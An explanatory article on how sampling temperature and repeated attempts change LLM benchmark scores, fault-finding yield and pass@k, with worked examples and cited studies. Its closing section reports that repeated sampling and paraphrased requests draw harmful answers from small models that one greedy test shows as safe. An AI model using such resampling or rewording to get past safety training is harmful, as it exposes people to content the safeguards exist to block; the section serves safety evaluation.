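The review time per real fault is the time per warning divided by the share of warnings that are true, so it rises steeply when most warnings are false. On large Java projects, 32% of the warnings from OpenAI's coding agent Codex (not the 2021 model of the same name) were false, compared with 82% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 98% for IRIS, a specialised tool that combined GPT-4 with a conventional analyser. At 25 minutes per warning, finding one real fault would take about 37 minutes with Codex, 2.3 hours with Claude Code and 19 hours with IRIS. However, Codex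 produced only 22 warnings across 15 projects, and the study could not measure how many faults Codex missed in them.

A model can do some of the work of separating true findings from false ones. Li and colleagues had Codex classify 6,442 warnings from all the tools as true or false, with access to each project's full code. They checked 621 of its decisions and agreed with 94.4%. Calling every warning false would have been right for only about two thirds of that sample. Some of the warnings were Codex's own, but it produced so few per project that the human check was large enough to cover them all.

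The fault that o3 found in 8% of runs would take roughly 36 runs to catch with 95% probability. At Heelan's rate, those runs would also produce about ten false reports, which would take a little over four hours to review at 25 minutes each. Requiring a majority of the 36 runs to agree would remove nearly all of that work, but it would leave almost no chance of finding the fault.

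## Does a lower temperature make a single answer better?

Someone who will use only one answer can't make up for a bad one by trying again. The usual advice is to lower the temperature, so that the model keeps to its most likely tokens.

Lowering the temperature makes most sense for long answers that a single bad token would ruin. Suppose that at every step a model gives a good token a probability of 99.9% and a bad token the remaining 0.1%. At T = 1, a 500-token answer avoids every bad token 61% of the time. At T = 0.5, the odds in favour of the good token rise from 999 to 1 to about a million to 1, and 99.95% of answers avoid every bad token. Greedy decoding never picks the bad token.

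A lower temperature can also make comparisons easier. If repeated runs give similar scores, a tester needs fewer of them to see whether a new prompt helps. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of zero did not reliably reduce the variation in coding agents' scores.

### A repeatable answer can still be wrong

In the example above, the most likely token was always the right one. Another example has two questions, each with only two possible answers, and the model answers each with a single token. At T = 1, it answers the first correctly 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time.

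| Temperature | First question right | Second question right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Lowering the temperature makes both answers more predictable, but the average score stays the same. On a real benchmark, the score rises or falls depending on how often the model's most likely answer is correct.

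With longer answers, greedy decoding can miss the answer that the model gives most often. Suppose three different openings each have a probability of 20% and lead to the right answer, while a fourth has a probability of 40% and leads to a wrong one. The model is right 60% of the time at T = 1 and 43% of the time at T = 0.5. With greedy decoding it is always wrong, because the most likely opening leads to the wrong answer.

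### Programming suffered most from sampling

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and six smaller open models, once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times at T = 1, depending on the benchmark. The table gives the greedy score first and the average sampled score second.

| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Yi-1.5 34B | Llama 3 8B |
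|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 64.6 / 49.3 | 58.5 / 31.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 67.6 / 64.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 83.2 / 82.2 | 47.8 / 50.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 34.9 / 35.0 | 26.8 / 29.2 |

On both HumanEval and GSM8K, greedy decoding beat the sampled average for all seven models. For Llama on HumanEval, the difference was too large to be due to chance. Its best and worst sampled runs were 18.3 points apart, so even the best of 128 runs cannot have scored above 50.1%, while greedy decoding scored 58.5%.

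On AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares each answer with another model's, six of the seven models did slightly better with sampling than with greedy decoding. Song and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval's requests are simpler and that half of them ask for information, whereas more than half of the requests in a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard, involve programming. On WildBench, another set of requests from real users, Llama scored 42.2 on creative tasks with greedy decoding and 42.4 with sampling, but its score on programming tasks fell from 24.1 to 16.0 with sampling.

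A plausible explanation is that one odd token, such as a wrong variable name, can stop a program from running, while an unusual word in an essay does little harm. At T = 1.5, Llama solved almost no mathematics or programming problems but still did fairly well on open-ended requests.

Sampling cut the scores of weaker models by a larger share. On GSM8K, Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) kept 45%, 58% and 86% of their greedy scores when sampled, and GPT-4-Turbo kept 99%. The decoding method can also change which model scores higher. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 7B was just ahead of Llama with greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but behind it with sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

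Song and colleagues illustrate the harm from sampling with a math problem. Manny pays $60 for ten karate lessons, and his parents will not sign him up again if the lessons he attends cost more than $10 each. He must attend at least six, so the most he can miss is four. Qwen2 7B gave this answer with greedy decoding but was wrong in 89% of 128 sampled attempts.

The greedy solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. It divides $60 by ten lessons to get a price of $6 each, then subtracts that 6 from the ten lessons. The result is right only because the price in dollars happens to equal the number of lessons Manny must attend. Greedy decoding would reliably repeat this answer, but if the $60 paid for 12 lessons, the same method would give 7 instead of the correct 6.

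### Multiple choice and factual recall barely changed

The small differences on MMLU-Redux agree with an earlier experiment by Renze and Guven (2024). *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) reports that Renze and Guven tested nine models on multiple-choice problems with five styles of prompt and found no statistically significant differences between temperatures of 0 and 1. A model can explain its choice in many different ways and still pick the same letter, so a slightly odd word usually doesn't change the answer.

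*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result with newer models in a test of factual recall. The test has 1,094 questions about facts on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and others as 27 August. A model gets full credit only if it recalls both versions without a search engine.

Pan and colleagues ran two Qwen models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B at temperatures of 0 and 1, with everything else unchanged. The share of questions that received full credit changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or about five questions. For every model, a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time.

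Temperature probably matters little here because recall depends mainly on whether the model has learned both versions. If it has never learned the second date, no temperature will make it recall that date reliably. The averages could have stayed stable even if individual answers changed, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, as in the example with two questions.

### Reasoning before answering can reverse the effect

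Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives sampling more chances to pick a bad token. In the first example, where every bad token is fatal, a 5,000-token answer at T = 1 would succeed less than 1% of the time. Reasoning models do much better than that, so either they rarely give bad tokens much probability or they can recover from them. A model that makes an arithmetic slip may correct it a few lines later, which a model that answers immediately cannot do.

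In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of answering. They asked six open models to write programs that simulate mechanical systems, such as a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with a row of swinging balls), and used software to compare each simulation with an expert's. They tested the models at 12 temperatures from 0 to 1, on 50 kinds of task with 20 variations each.

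Without extended reasoning, the two Gemma 4 models hardly changed with temperature, and the other four got worse as it rose. Ministral-3 14B fell the most, from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1. With 1,000 tasks at each temperature, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got worse as the temperature rose when its reasoning was set to "low", but got better when it was set to "medium". Because the model and the tasks were the same, this is better evidence that reasoning changes the effect of temperature than a comparison between different models would be.

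Gerstmayr and colleagues did not test why a higher temperature helped. One possible reason is that greedy decoding can trap a model in a loop. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the likeliest continuation may be the same phrase again, and without random draws the model keeps choosing it. Salah and Muneer report that the developer of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, recommends temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. Loops have more chances to start in a long chain of reasoning, and a model that reaches its output limit while repeating itself never gives an answer.

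However, loops cannot be a serious problem for every reasoning model. Pan and colleagues counted responses that broke down as failures, and three of their four models still failed slightly less often at T = 0 than at T = 1. Their questions need only short answers, so the models may have had less to work out than for a simulation program.

Training may explain why the Gemma models hardly changed even without reasoning. Song and colleagues found that several methods of training on people's preferences made Llama's scores on most benchmarks more consistent across repeated runs. If training has already concentrated the probability on a few good tokens, lowering the temperature has little further effect.

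Salah and Muneer studied reasoning and temperature together, but their experiment was too small to support firm conclusions. They tested xAI's Grok-4.1 on 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with reasoning on and off, at four temperatures, and with and without an instruction to work step by step. The model answered each problem once per set-up. The table gives the number of correct answers with reasoning on.

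| Temperature | Plain prompt | "Step by step" prompt | Total of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 | 44 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 | 43 |
| 1 | 20 | 23 | 43 |

They recommend a plain prompt at a temperature of 0.4 to 0.7, which scored 59.0%, compared with 53.8% at zero. The difference is two problems, and two runs with identical settings could easily differ by as much. The instruction to work step by step did best at a temperature of 1, where the plain prompt did worst, which also looks more like noise than a consistent pattern.

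They also report that reasoning improved results sixfold at T = 0 and 14.3-fold at T = 1. Nearly all of the difference between those ratios comes from the results without reasoning, which were 7 correct answers out of 78 at T = 0 and 3 at T = 1. If temperature made no difference, ten correct answers would still split at least this unevenly about a third of the time. The totals with reasoning are more useful, and they give no sign that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 hurts a reasoning model, though a loss of a few points would not show up in them.

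### Which models still accept a temperature

Testers often can no longer choose the temperature. Anthropic has removed the setting in stages. In 2025, it told developers moving to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. For Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, it rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave all three out.

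Models with downloadable weights still allow any temperature, because testers can run them on their own machines. For these models, except DeepSeek-R1, the table gives the recommended values that Pan and colleagues followed.

| Model | Temperature setting |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Leave out; some values cause an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can cause an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Any value except the default causes an error |
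| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Adjustable |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored |
| Gemma 4, GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | Adjustable; 1.0 recommended |
| OLMo 3 | Adjustable; 0.6 recommended |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Adjustable; 0.5 to 0.7 recommended |

None of the recommended values is zero. DeepSeek cites the risk of repetition, but Anthropic gives no reason for its Fable 5.2 instruction. One possible reason is that the setting interferes with watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the company's watermark if a request changes the temperature. Any link between this and the decision to remove the setting is a guess.

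A tester may also wrongly believe that a temperature setting took effect. OpenRouter ignores a temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error. Pan and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for all the models they used through a company's online service, including Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic would have returned an error for that setting on Opus 4.8, so either the requests left it out or intermediate software removed it. Their comparison of temperatures is unaffected because it used only models with downloadable weights.

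### What a tester can still control

When the temperature is fixed, a tester can still choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and often how much the model reasons. Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons, but it has five effort levels that control how deeply. Changing the effort level may change the one-try success rate, but it does not make the model keep to its most likely tokens, as lowering the temperature would. A tester who wants a steadier score from a model with a fixed temperature has to average several attempts.

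The default effort also differs between models. It is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2, so a tester who doesn't set it compares the two at different levels. Anthropic also counts reasoning tokens towards the output limit. If the limit is low, Fable 5.2 can use all its tokens on reasoning and stop before it writes any answer, which an automatic scorer might record as a failure to solve the task.

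## Why can a low temperature find less when many attempts are allowed?

At a temperature of zero, with every other source of variation removed, a task's one-try success rate p is either 0 or 1, so a thousand attempts solve the same tasks as one. A temperature slightly above zero has nearly the same effect, because other answers are possible but may be too rare to appear in any realistic number of attempts.

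Consider again a model whose next token at T = 1 is A with probability 70%, B with 25% and C with 5%. On an easy task, A starts the right approach, which the model then always completes. On a hard task, only C starts the right approach, which the model then completes 80% of the time.

| Temperature | Easy task, 1 attempt | Easy task, 100 attempts | Hard task, 1 attempt | Hard task, 100 attempts |
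|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | almost 100% | 4% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 88% | almost 100% | 0.36% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 99.4% | almost 100% | 0.00015% | 0.015% |

With one attempt per task, a low temperature gains more on the easy task than it loses on the hard one. With 100 attempts, every setting solves the easy task, so a low temperature has no advantage there and still does worse on the hard one.

### How success rates change with temperature

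*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured this on real tasks with four open models: GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 7B Instruct, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. Each model worked through the programming tasks of LiveCodeBench, the mathematics problems of MATH-500, and Hi-ToM's multiple-choice puzzles about what one character thinks another believes. The models typically made 1,500 attempts at each task at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, and often about 10,000 on the harder programming tasks.

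Plots of each task's success rate against temperature showed two typical curves. If greedy decoding gives the right answer, the curve starts at 100% and falls as the temperature rises. If it gives a wrong answer, the curve starts at 0%, climbs to a peak and then falls. Some of these peaks occur at temperatures just above zero, mostly on easy tasks where the model needs only a little randomness to move off a wrong first choice. Harder tasks usually had narrower peaks, so fewer temperatures worked well.

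The single peak is partly an assumption, because the procedure for smoothing the measurements allowed only curves with one peak. Orly and colleagues report that very few tasks clearly departed from that shape. They left out tasks that went unsolved at every temperature and tasks whose estimated success rate never reached 0.1%, because a handful of successes is too few to fit a curve to.

The table gives pass@k for Mistral on the 359 LiveCodeBench tasks that remained, out of 975.

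| Temperature | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.8% | 26.6% | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| 0.3 | 18.6% | 38.0% | 55.3% | 66.0% |
| 0.5 | 18.1% | 43.8% | 66.5% | 79.5% |
| 0.8 | 16.4% | 47.5% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| 1.0 | 14.3% | 46.6% | 73.9% | 89.1% |
| 1.5 | 5.2% | 27.3% | 50.9% | 65.9% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.4% |

A tester who tuned the temperature on single attempts would choose 0.3 and, with 512 attempts, solve 66% of these tasks instead of 89%. At 0.1 the loss is larger still. Eight attempts at a temperature of 1.0 solved 37.4% of the tasks, about as many as 512 attempts at 0.1. (Counting the excluded tasks as failures, 89.1% of 359 is about a third of the full benchmark.)

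The best temperature did not always rise with the number of attempts. The next table shows which single temperature solved the most tasks.

| Benchmark and model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
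| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500, Mistral 7B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS scored lower at a temperature of 0.1 than at 0.9, both with one attempt (34.4% against 40.8%) and with 512 (81.4% against 96.9%). For Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, 0.1 was the best temperature for a single attempt, but the model scored only 1.2 points higher there than at 1.0. With 512 attempts, it scored 20 points lower at 0.1 than at 1.0.

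On Hi-ToM the best temperatures were much higher, up to 3.0 for Qwen3-8B. Lucky guesses probably explain part of this. Each question has 15 options, so 16 random guesses include the right answer 67% of the time. Orly and colleagues also kept only questions that the models rarely got right in a first round.

### The best temperature for one task does not depend on k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, reported that the best temperature rose with the number of attempts for a version of the model with 679 million parameters. On HumanEval, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. For a version with extra training on correct solutions, the paper used 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) found that the prompt and temperature with the best pass@1 for Codex scored 42.7 points lower on pass@100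 than the unmodified prompt, which reached 98.8%. Since the prompt had changed too, the temperature may not account for the whole difference.

The Codex paper explains the shift by diversity. Higher temperatures produce more varied programs, and pass@k requires only one of them to be correct. Many later papers repeat this explanation, but it can't be the whole story, because for any one task the best temperature is the same for every k. The proof takes two lines:

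1. For a fixed k, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ increases whenever p increases.
2. The temperature with the highest p therefore also has the highest pass@k, whatever k is.

Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, argues that variety helps only if it raises the chance that any single attempt is correct, and credits the argument to Slocum and colleagues. It assumes that attempts are independent and that the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time at two different temperatures. When it is wrong, it always makes the same mistake at one temperature, but makes 99 different mistakes at the other. A hundred attempts include the right answer 63% of the time in both cases.

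Variety can be useful in itself when a method compares answers. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes a way to detect programming errors without knowing the right output. The method generates several programs for the same task with GPT-4o, runs them on the same inputs, and treats differing outputs as a sign of error. A higher temperature raised the detection rate. At a temperature of 0.6, using 50 programs per task instead of 10 raised it from about 70% to 83% on HumanEval. The method is meant to detect wrong answers, whereas pass@k counts tasks with at least one right answer.

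### Why the best temperature for a benchmark can move

A benchmark contains many tasks, and they can respond to temperature in opposite ways. Jeong gives an example in which half the tasks are easy and half are hard, with success rates of

easy: 0.60 − 0.30t
hard: 0.25 + 0.15t

where t runs from 0 to 1. It is best to read t as a position between a low and a high temperature, because at a true temperature of zero each task would succeed always or never.

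With one attempt, the average score is 0.425 − 0.075t, which is highest at t = 0. With k attempts, the share of tasks that remain unsolved is

½ (0.40 + 0.30t)ᵏ + ½ (0.75 − 0.15t)ᵏ

For k above 1, setting the derivative to zero gives the t that makes this share smallest:

t = (0.75 − 0.40r) / (0.15 + 0.30r), where r = 2^(1/(k − 1))

At k = 2 the result is negative, so the best allowed value is still t = 0.

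| Attempts | Best t | Success rate on an easy task | Success rate on a hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 44% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 40% | 35% |
| No limit | 0.78 | 37% | 37% |

For any number of attempts k, each easy task is most likely to be solved at t = 0 and each hard task at t = 1, but k changes how much each group affects the overall score. At t = 0, ten attempts leave only 0.01% of the easy tasks unsolved but 5.6% of the hard ones, so nearly all the room for improvement is in the hard group. Raising t to 0.67 makes a single attempt at an easy task much less reliable, but ten attempts still solve 99.4% of the easy tasks, and they now solve 98.7% of the hard ones. Overall, pass@10 rises from 97.2% to 99.0%, while pass@1 falls from 42.5% to 37.5%.

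The best temperature can also fall as the number of attempts, k, grows. In Jeong's counterexample, a fifth of the tasks have a success rate of 0.70 − 0.60t at temperature t, and the rest have 0.20 + 0.60t. With one attempt, the average is 0.30 + 0.36t, so t = 1 is best. At that temperature, the larger group succeeds 80% of the time and the smaller group only 10%. With more attempts, nearly all tasks in the larger group are solved, so most remaining failures are in the smaller group, which does better at a lower t. The best t drops to 0.97 for two attempts and 0.72 for three, and approaches 0.42 as k grows.

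Jeong proves that the best temperature never falls as the number of attempts, k, grows, provided two conditions hold. First, at every temperature, a small increase in temperature must help tasks with low success rates proportionally more than tasks with high success rates, or hurt them proportionally less. Second, the curve of pass@k against temperature must have a single peak for every k. Jeong did not test either condition on a language model.

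Measurements by Orly and colleagues suggest that the best temperature is often, but not always, higher for harder tasks. If we leave out the tasks whose best temperature was near zero, the average best temperature rose gently with difficulty for all four models on LiveCodeBench. On MATH-500 it rose for three models, but for Qwen3-8B it fell from 1.14 among the easiest tasks to 0.99 among the hardest.

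The number of attempts, k, matters a lot when choosing a temperature. Suppose a different temperature multiplies a task's success rate per attempt, p, by 1.5, and the tester makes 100 attempts. If p was 10%, the model would almost certainly have solved the task anyway. If p was 0.01%, the chance of solving it at least once rises only from 1% to 1.5%. If p was 1%, that chance rises from 63% to 78%. The choice of temperature therefore matters most for tasks with p near 1/k, which are harder tasks when k is larger.

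A tester can choose a good temperature without knowing exactly how hard the tasks will be. Orly and colleagues randomly changed the mix of easy and hard questions, chose the best temperature for the altered mix, and then scored that temperature on the original questions. Even when the mix was heavily altered, about 90% of the chosen temperatures scored within 10% of the best score.

### Does it help to mix temperatures?

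If different tasks are solved most often at different temperatures, spreading the attempts over several temperatures might solve more of them. Wu and colleagues, who ran the zero-counting problem 1,024 times, tried this with four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. They made 1,024 attempts per task at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one attempt with greedy decoding. The combined attempts solved 7.3 percentage points more tasks, on average, than the 1,024 attempts at 0.6 alone.

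One-attempt accuracy was almost identical across the temperatures. Most correct answers come from tasks that the models solve at any temperature, so a rare success on a hard task hardly changes the average.

The 7.3 points overstate the benefit of mixing, because the mixture had about 12 times as many attempts. Chance alone can also make different temperatures appear to solve different tasks. If each attempt at a task had a 0.1% chance of success at every temperature, a batch of 1,024 attempts would include at least one success 64% of the time. Across 12 such batches, one per temperature, the task would appear solvable at some temperatures and unsolvable at others more than 99% of the time.

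Wu and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using one model on the 30 problems of the 2025 mathematics contest. Their check for guesses showed that 13,312 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 solved nothing that the first 1,024 had not. Spreading a similar number of attempts over all the temperatures solved two more problems. This is some evidence that temperature matters for particular problems, but it rests on only two. Even if temperature had no effect, the probability that one large batch solves a very hard problem and an equally large second batch misses it could be as high as 25% for each problem.

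Orly and colleagues compared mixtures of temperatures with single temperatures, allowing both the same number of attempts, k. For each k, they calculated how to divide the attempts among temperatures to solve the most tasks. The best mixture beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. But when they chose the single temperature separately for each k, most of that advantage disappeared. In their LiveCodeBench results, the largest remaining gain was half a percentage point, for Qwen3-8B with two attempts. That figure may slightly overstate the mixture's advantage, since they chose and scored the mixture on the same tasks.

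A simple example shows why mixing temperatures gains so little. Suppose each of two tasks has p = 1% at its own best temperature and almost no chance of success at the other's. If 100 attempts per task are split evenly between the two temperatures, each task gets 50 useful attempts and a 39.5% chance of success. If both tasks have p = 0.7% at a temperature in between, using that temperature for all 100 attempts gives each a 50.5% chance. Mixing does better only if p at the intermediate temperature is less than about half its best value. At p = 0.4%, for example, the intermediate temperature gives a 33% chance of success. On most tasks of similar difficulty, the useful temperature ranges overlapped enough for an intermediate temperature to work.

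Mixing temperatures is still a reasonable choice for someone who cannot tune the temperature first. Dividing the attempts evenly over the whole range was worse than using the best single temperature, since some attempts go to settings that hardly ever work, but it avoids relying on a very bad one. With 512 attempts, the even division solved 83.3% of Mistral's LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 66.0% at 0.3, the best temperature for one attempt.

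Wu and colleagues found two ways to reduce the computing needed for a mixture of temperatures. They left out temperatures between 0.1 and 0.3, because higher temperatures could also produce the solutions found there. They also stopped working on a task once the same answer made up at least 80% of the answers at every temperature. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, these changes cut the computing by 54% without reducing the number of tasks solved. But an answer can be wrong even when most attempts produce it. For Qwen3-1.7B on Hi-ToM, the same changes reduced the share of questions solved from 55% to 42%.

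### Why a very high temperature also fails

Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more likely, whether they are good or bad, and a vocabulary contains far more bad ones. If, as before, a model gives the right token a probability of 99.9% at T = 1, and 100,000 wrong tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally, each wrong token has a probability of one in 100 million.

| Temperature | Probability of the right token | Probability of 500 right tokens in a row |
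|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 61% |
| 1.2 | 97.9% | 0.002% |
| 1.5 | 68% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 9% | almost 0 |

At T = 1.2, even 1,000 attempts would include an error-free answer only about 2% of the time. Real answers are less likely to fail, since most steps allow several good tokens, but Mistral's performance fell in a similarly sharp way. Its pass@512 dropped from 89.1% at a temperature of 1.0 to 65.9% at 1.5 and 4.4% at 2.0.

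Cut-off rules that remove unlikely tokens can delay this collapse. In the example at T = 1.2, top-p with a threshold of 95%, applied after the temperature, would keep only the right token. The Codex experiments used that threshold throughout. A temperature that works well in one experiment may therefore be too high in another with a different cut-off.

### Evidence from security tasks and frontier models

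The arithmetic for a benchmark also applies to a fault search if we treat each fault as a separate task with its own p. A higher temperature would increase the number of distinct faults found across all runs if it made the faults that the model usually misses easier to find. However, no published experiment appears to have counted confirmed faults over many runs at different temperatures.

The closest study is *How Effective Are They?* (2023), which tested models on writing fuzz drivers. A fuzz driver is a short program that passes a fuzzer's generated inputs to one function in a software library to look for crashes. The study used 86 functions from 30 C projects and counted a function as solved if the model wrote at least one working driver for it. The table shows how many functions GPT-4 solved.

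| Temperature | Bare prompt, 1 attempt | Bare prompt, 40 attempts | Varied prompts with error messages, up to 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 12 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 30 | 78 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 30 | 76 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

With one attempt, temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 performed equally well. With 40 attempts, sampling at 0.5 or 1.0 solved two and a half times as many functions as sampling at 0. Repetition at temperature 0 still added three functions, probably because the outputs of commercial services vary slightly even with greedy decoding.

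In the last column, the prompts included randomly chosen documentation or example code, and the model received error messages so that it could repair its drivers. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1.0 made almost no difference, and the study suggests that the changing prompts supplied the randomness instead. The model was also close to the maximum of 86, which left less room for a difference. The result from a simpler set-up fits this explanation. With a fixed description of each function, GPT-4 solved 29 functions at temperature 0 and 41 at 0.5. Adding a randomly chosen example to each prompt raised these figures to 55 and 63, which reduced the gap from 12 functions to 8.

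These results are for a 2023 model. Newer security studies have varied the temperature, but they do not report how many tasks a model solves over repeated attempts at each setting:

- *PentestEval* (2025) measured six stages of a simulated attack on a computer system. Average scores at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 differed by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *From Trace to Line* (2025) tested an agent that locates real vulnerabilities. With GPT-4.1, it detected 51.0% at a temperature of 0.2 and 50.8% at 0.6.
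- *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) used 50 hacking puzzles. Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most, 38, at a temperature of 1.0, and GPT-4.1 did best at 0.6, with 21.

Similar single-attempt scores at different temperatures do not rule out a large effect over many attempts. On fuzz drivers, GPT-4's results at three temperatures were identical with one attempt but differed with 40.

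The question is just as open for frontier models. The largest model that Orly and colleagues tested has about 20 billion parameters, and they leave state-of-the-art systems to future work. They also ran their models without a separate reasoning stage on mathematics and Hi-ToM, so those results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering. Some current models no longer let users set the temperature, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on them.

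## How much harmful output does a one-answer safety test miss?

Repeated queries also raise the chance of output that developers want to prevent, such as help with a crime. If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million and receives a million queries a day, it will produce one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

Tests rarely come close to ruling out a harmful-answer rate as low as one in a million. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 harmless answers in a row are still consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers per million. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million harmless answers in a row. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, a result that is still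 consistent with a misgrading rate of up to about 0.1%.

Sampling one answer to each of many typical queries gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate of harmful answers, just as running a benchmark once gives an unbiased estimate of the average success rate. But one answer is little evidence of how often a particular request gets a harmful answer. A request that gets one 0.1% of the time will pass a one-answer test 99.9% of the time, and a test of 313 such requests will find no harmful answers 73% of the time.

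Greedy decoding can also misstate the average harmfulness of a model's answers. If it produces a refusal, the test records no harm for that request, even if one in ten sampled answers would be harmful.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared single and repeated answers from five small open models. The study used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark, such as a request for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The requests had no added text designed to get around the models' safety training. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

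| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows pass@10,000 for harm, which is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B's 74% is therefore not the share of its answers that were harmful. Harmful answers were rare for most requests, and in a further test on 100 of them, only 11% produced a harmful answer from this model within 100 attempts. A person who asks once will usually get a refusal, but someone who keeps asking, or one of many people who each ask once, may get a harmful answer.

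The number of attempts also affected which model looked safer. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to five of the 313 requests. Within 100 attempts, Qwen gave harmful answers to 17% of the smaller set and Llama to 11%. After about 1,000 attempts the order reversed, and at 10,000 Llama's rate was ten percentage points higher than Qwen's. The ranking of the other three models did not change.

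Even 10,000 answers to one wording of a request do not show how a model responds to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, and found that the estimated chance of a harmful answer could differ by several orders of magnitude from one paraphrase to another. For each of the 100 requests in the smaller set, they then sampled 100 answers to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11% to 61%.

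All five models are small, and none reasoned at length before answering. The experiment shows that a greedy test can miss a great deal of harmful output, but we cannot infer from its percentages how much a test of a frontier model would miss.

### Could judge errors explain the result?

Each model produced more than three million answers, too many for people to read, so Angell and colleagues used a judge, a small model that other researchers had trained to rate answers to these requests. The judge scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the team counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

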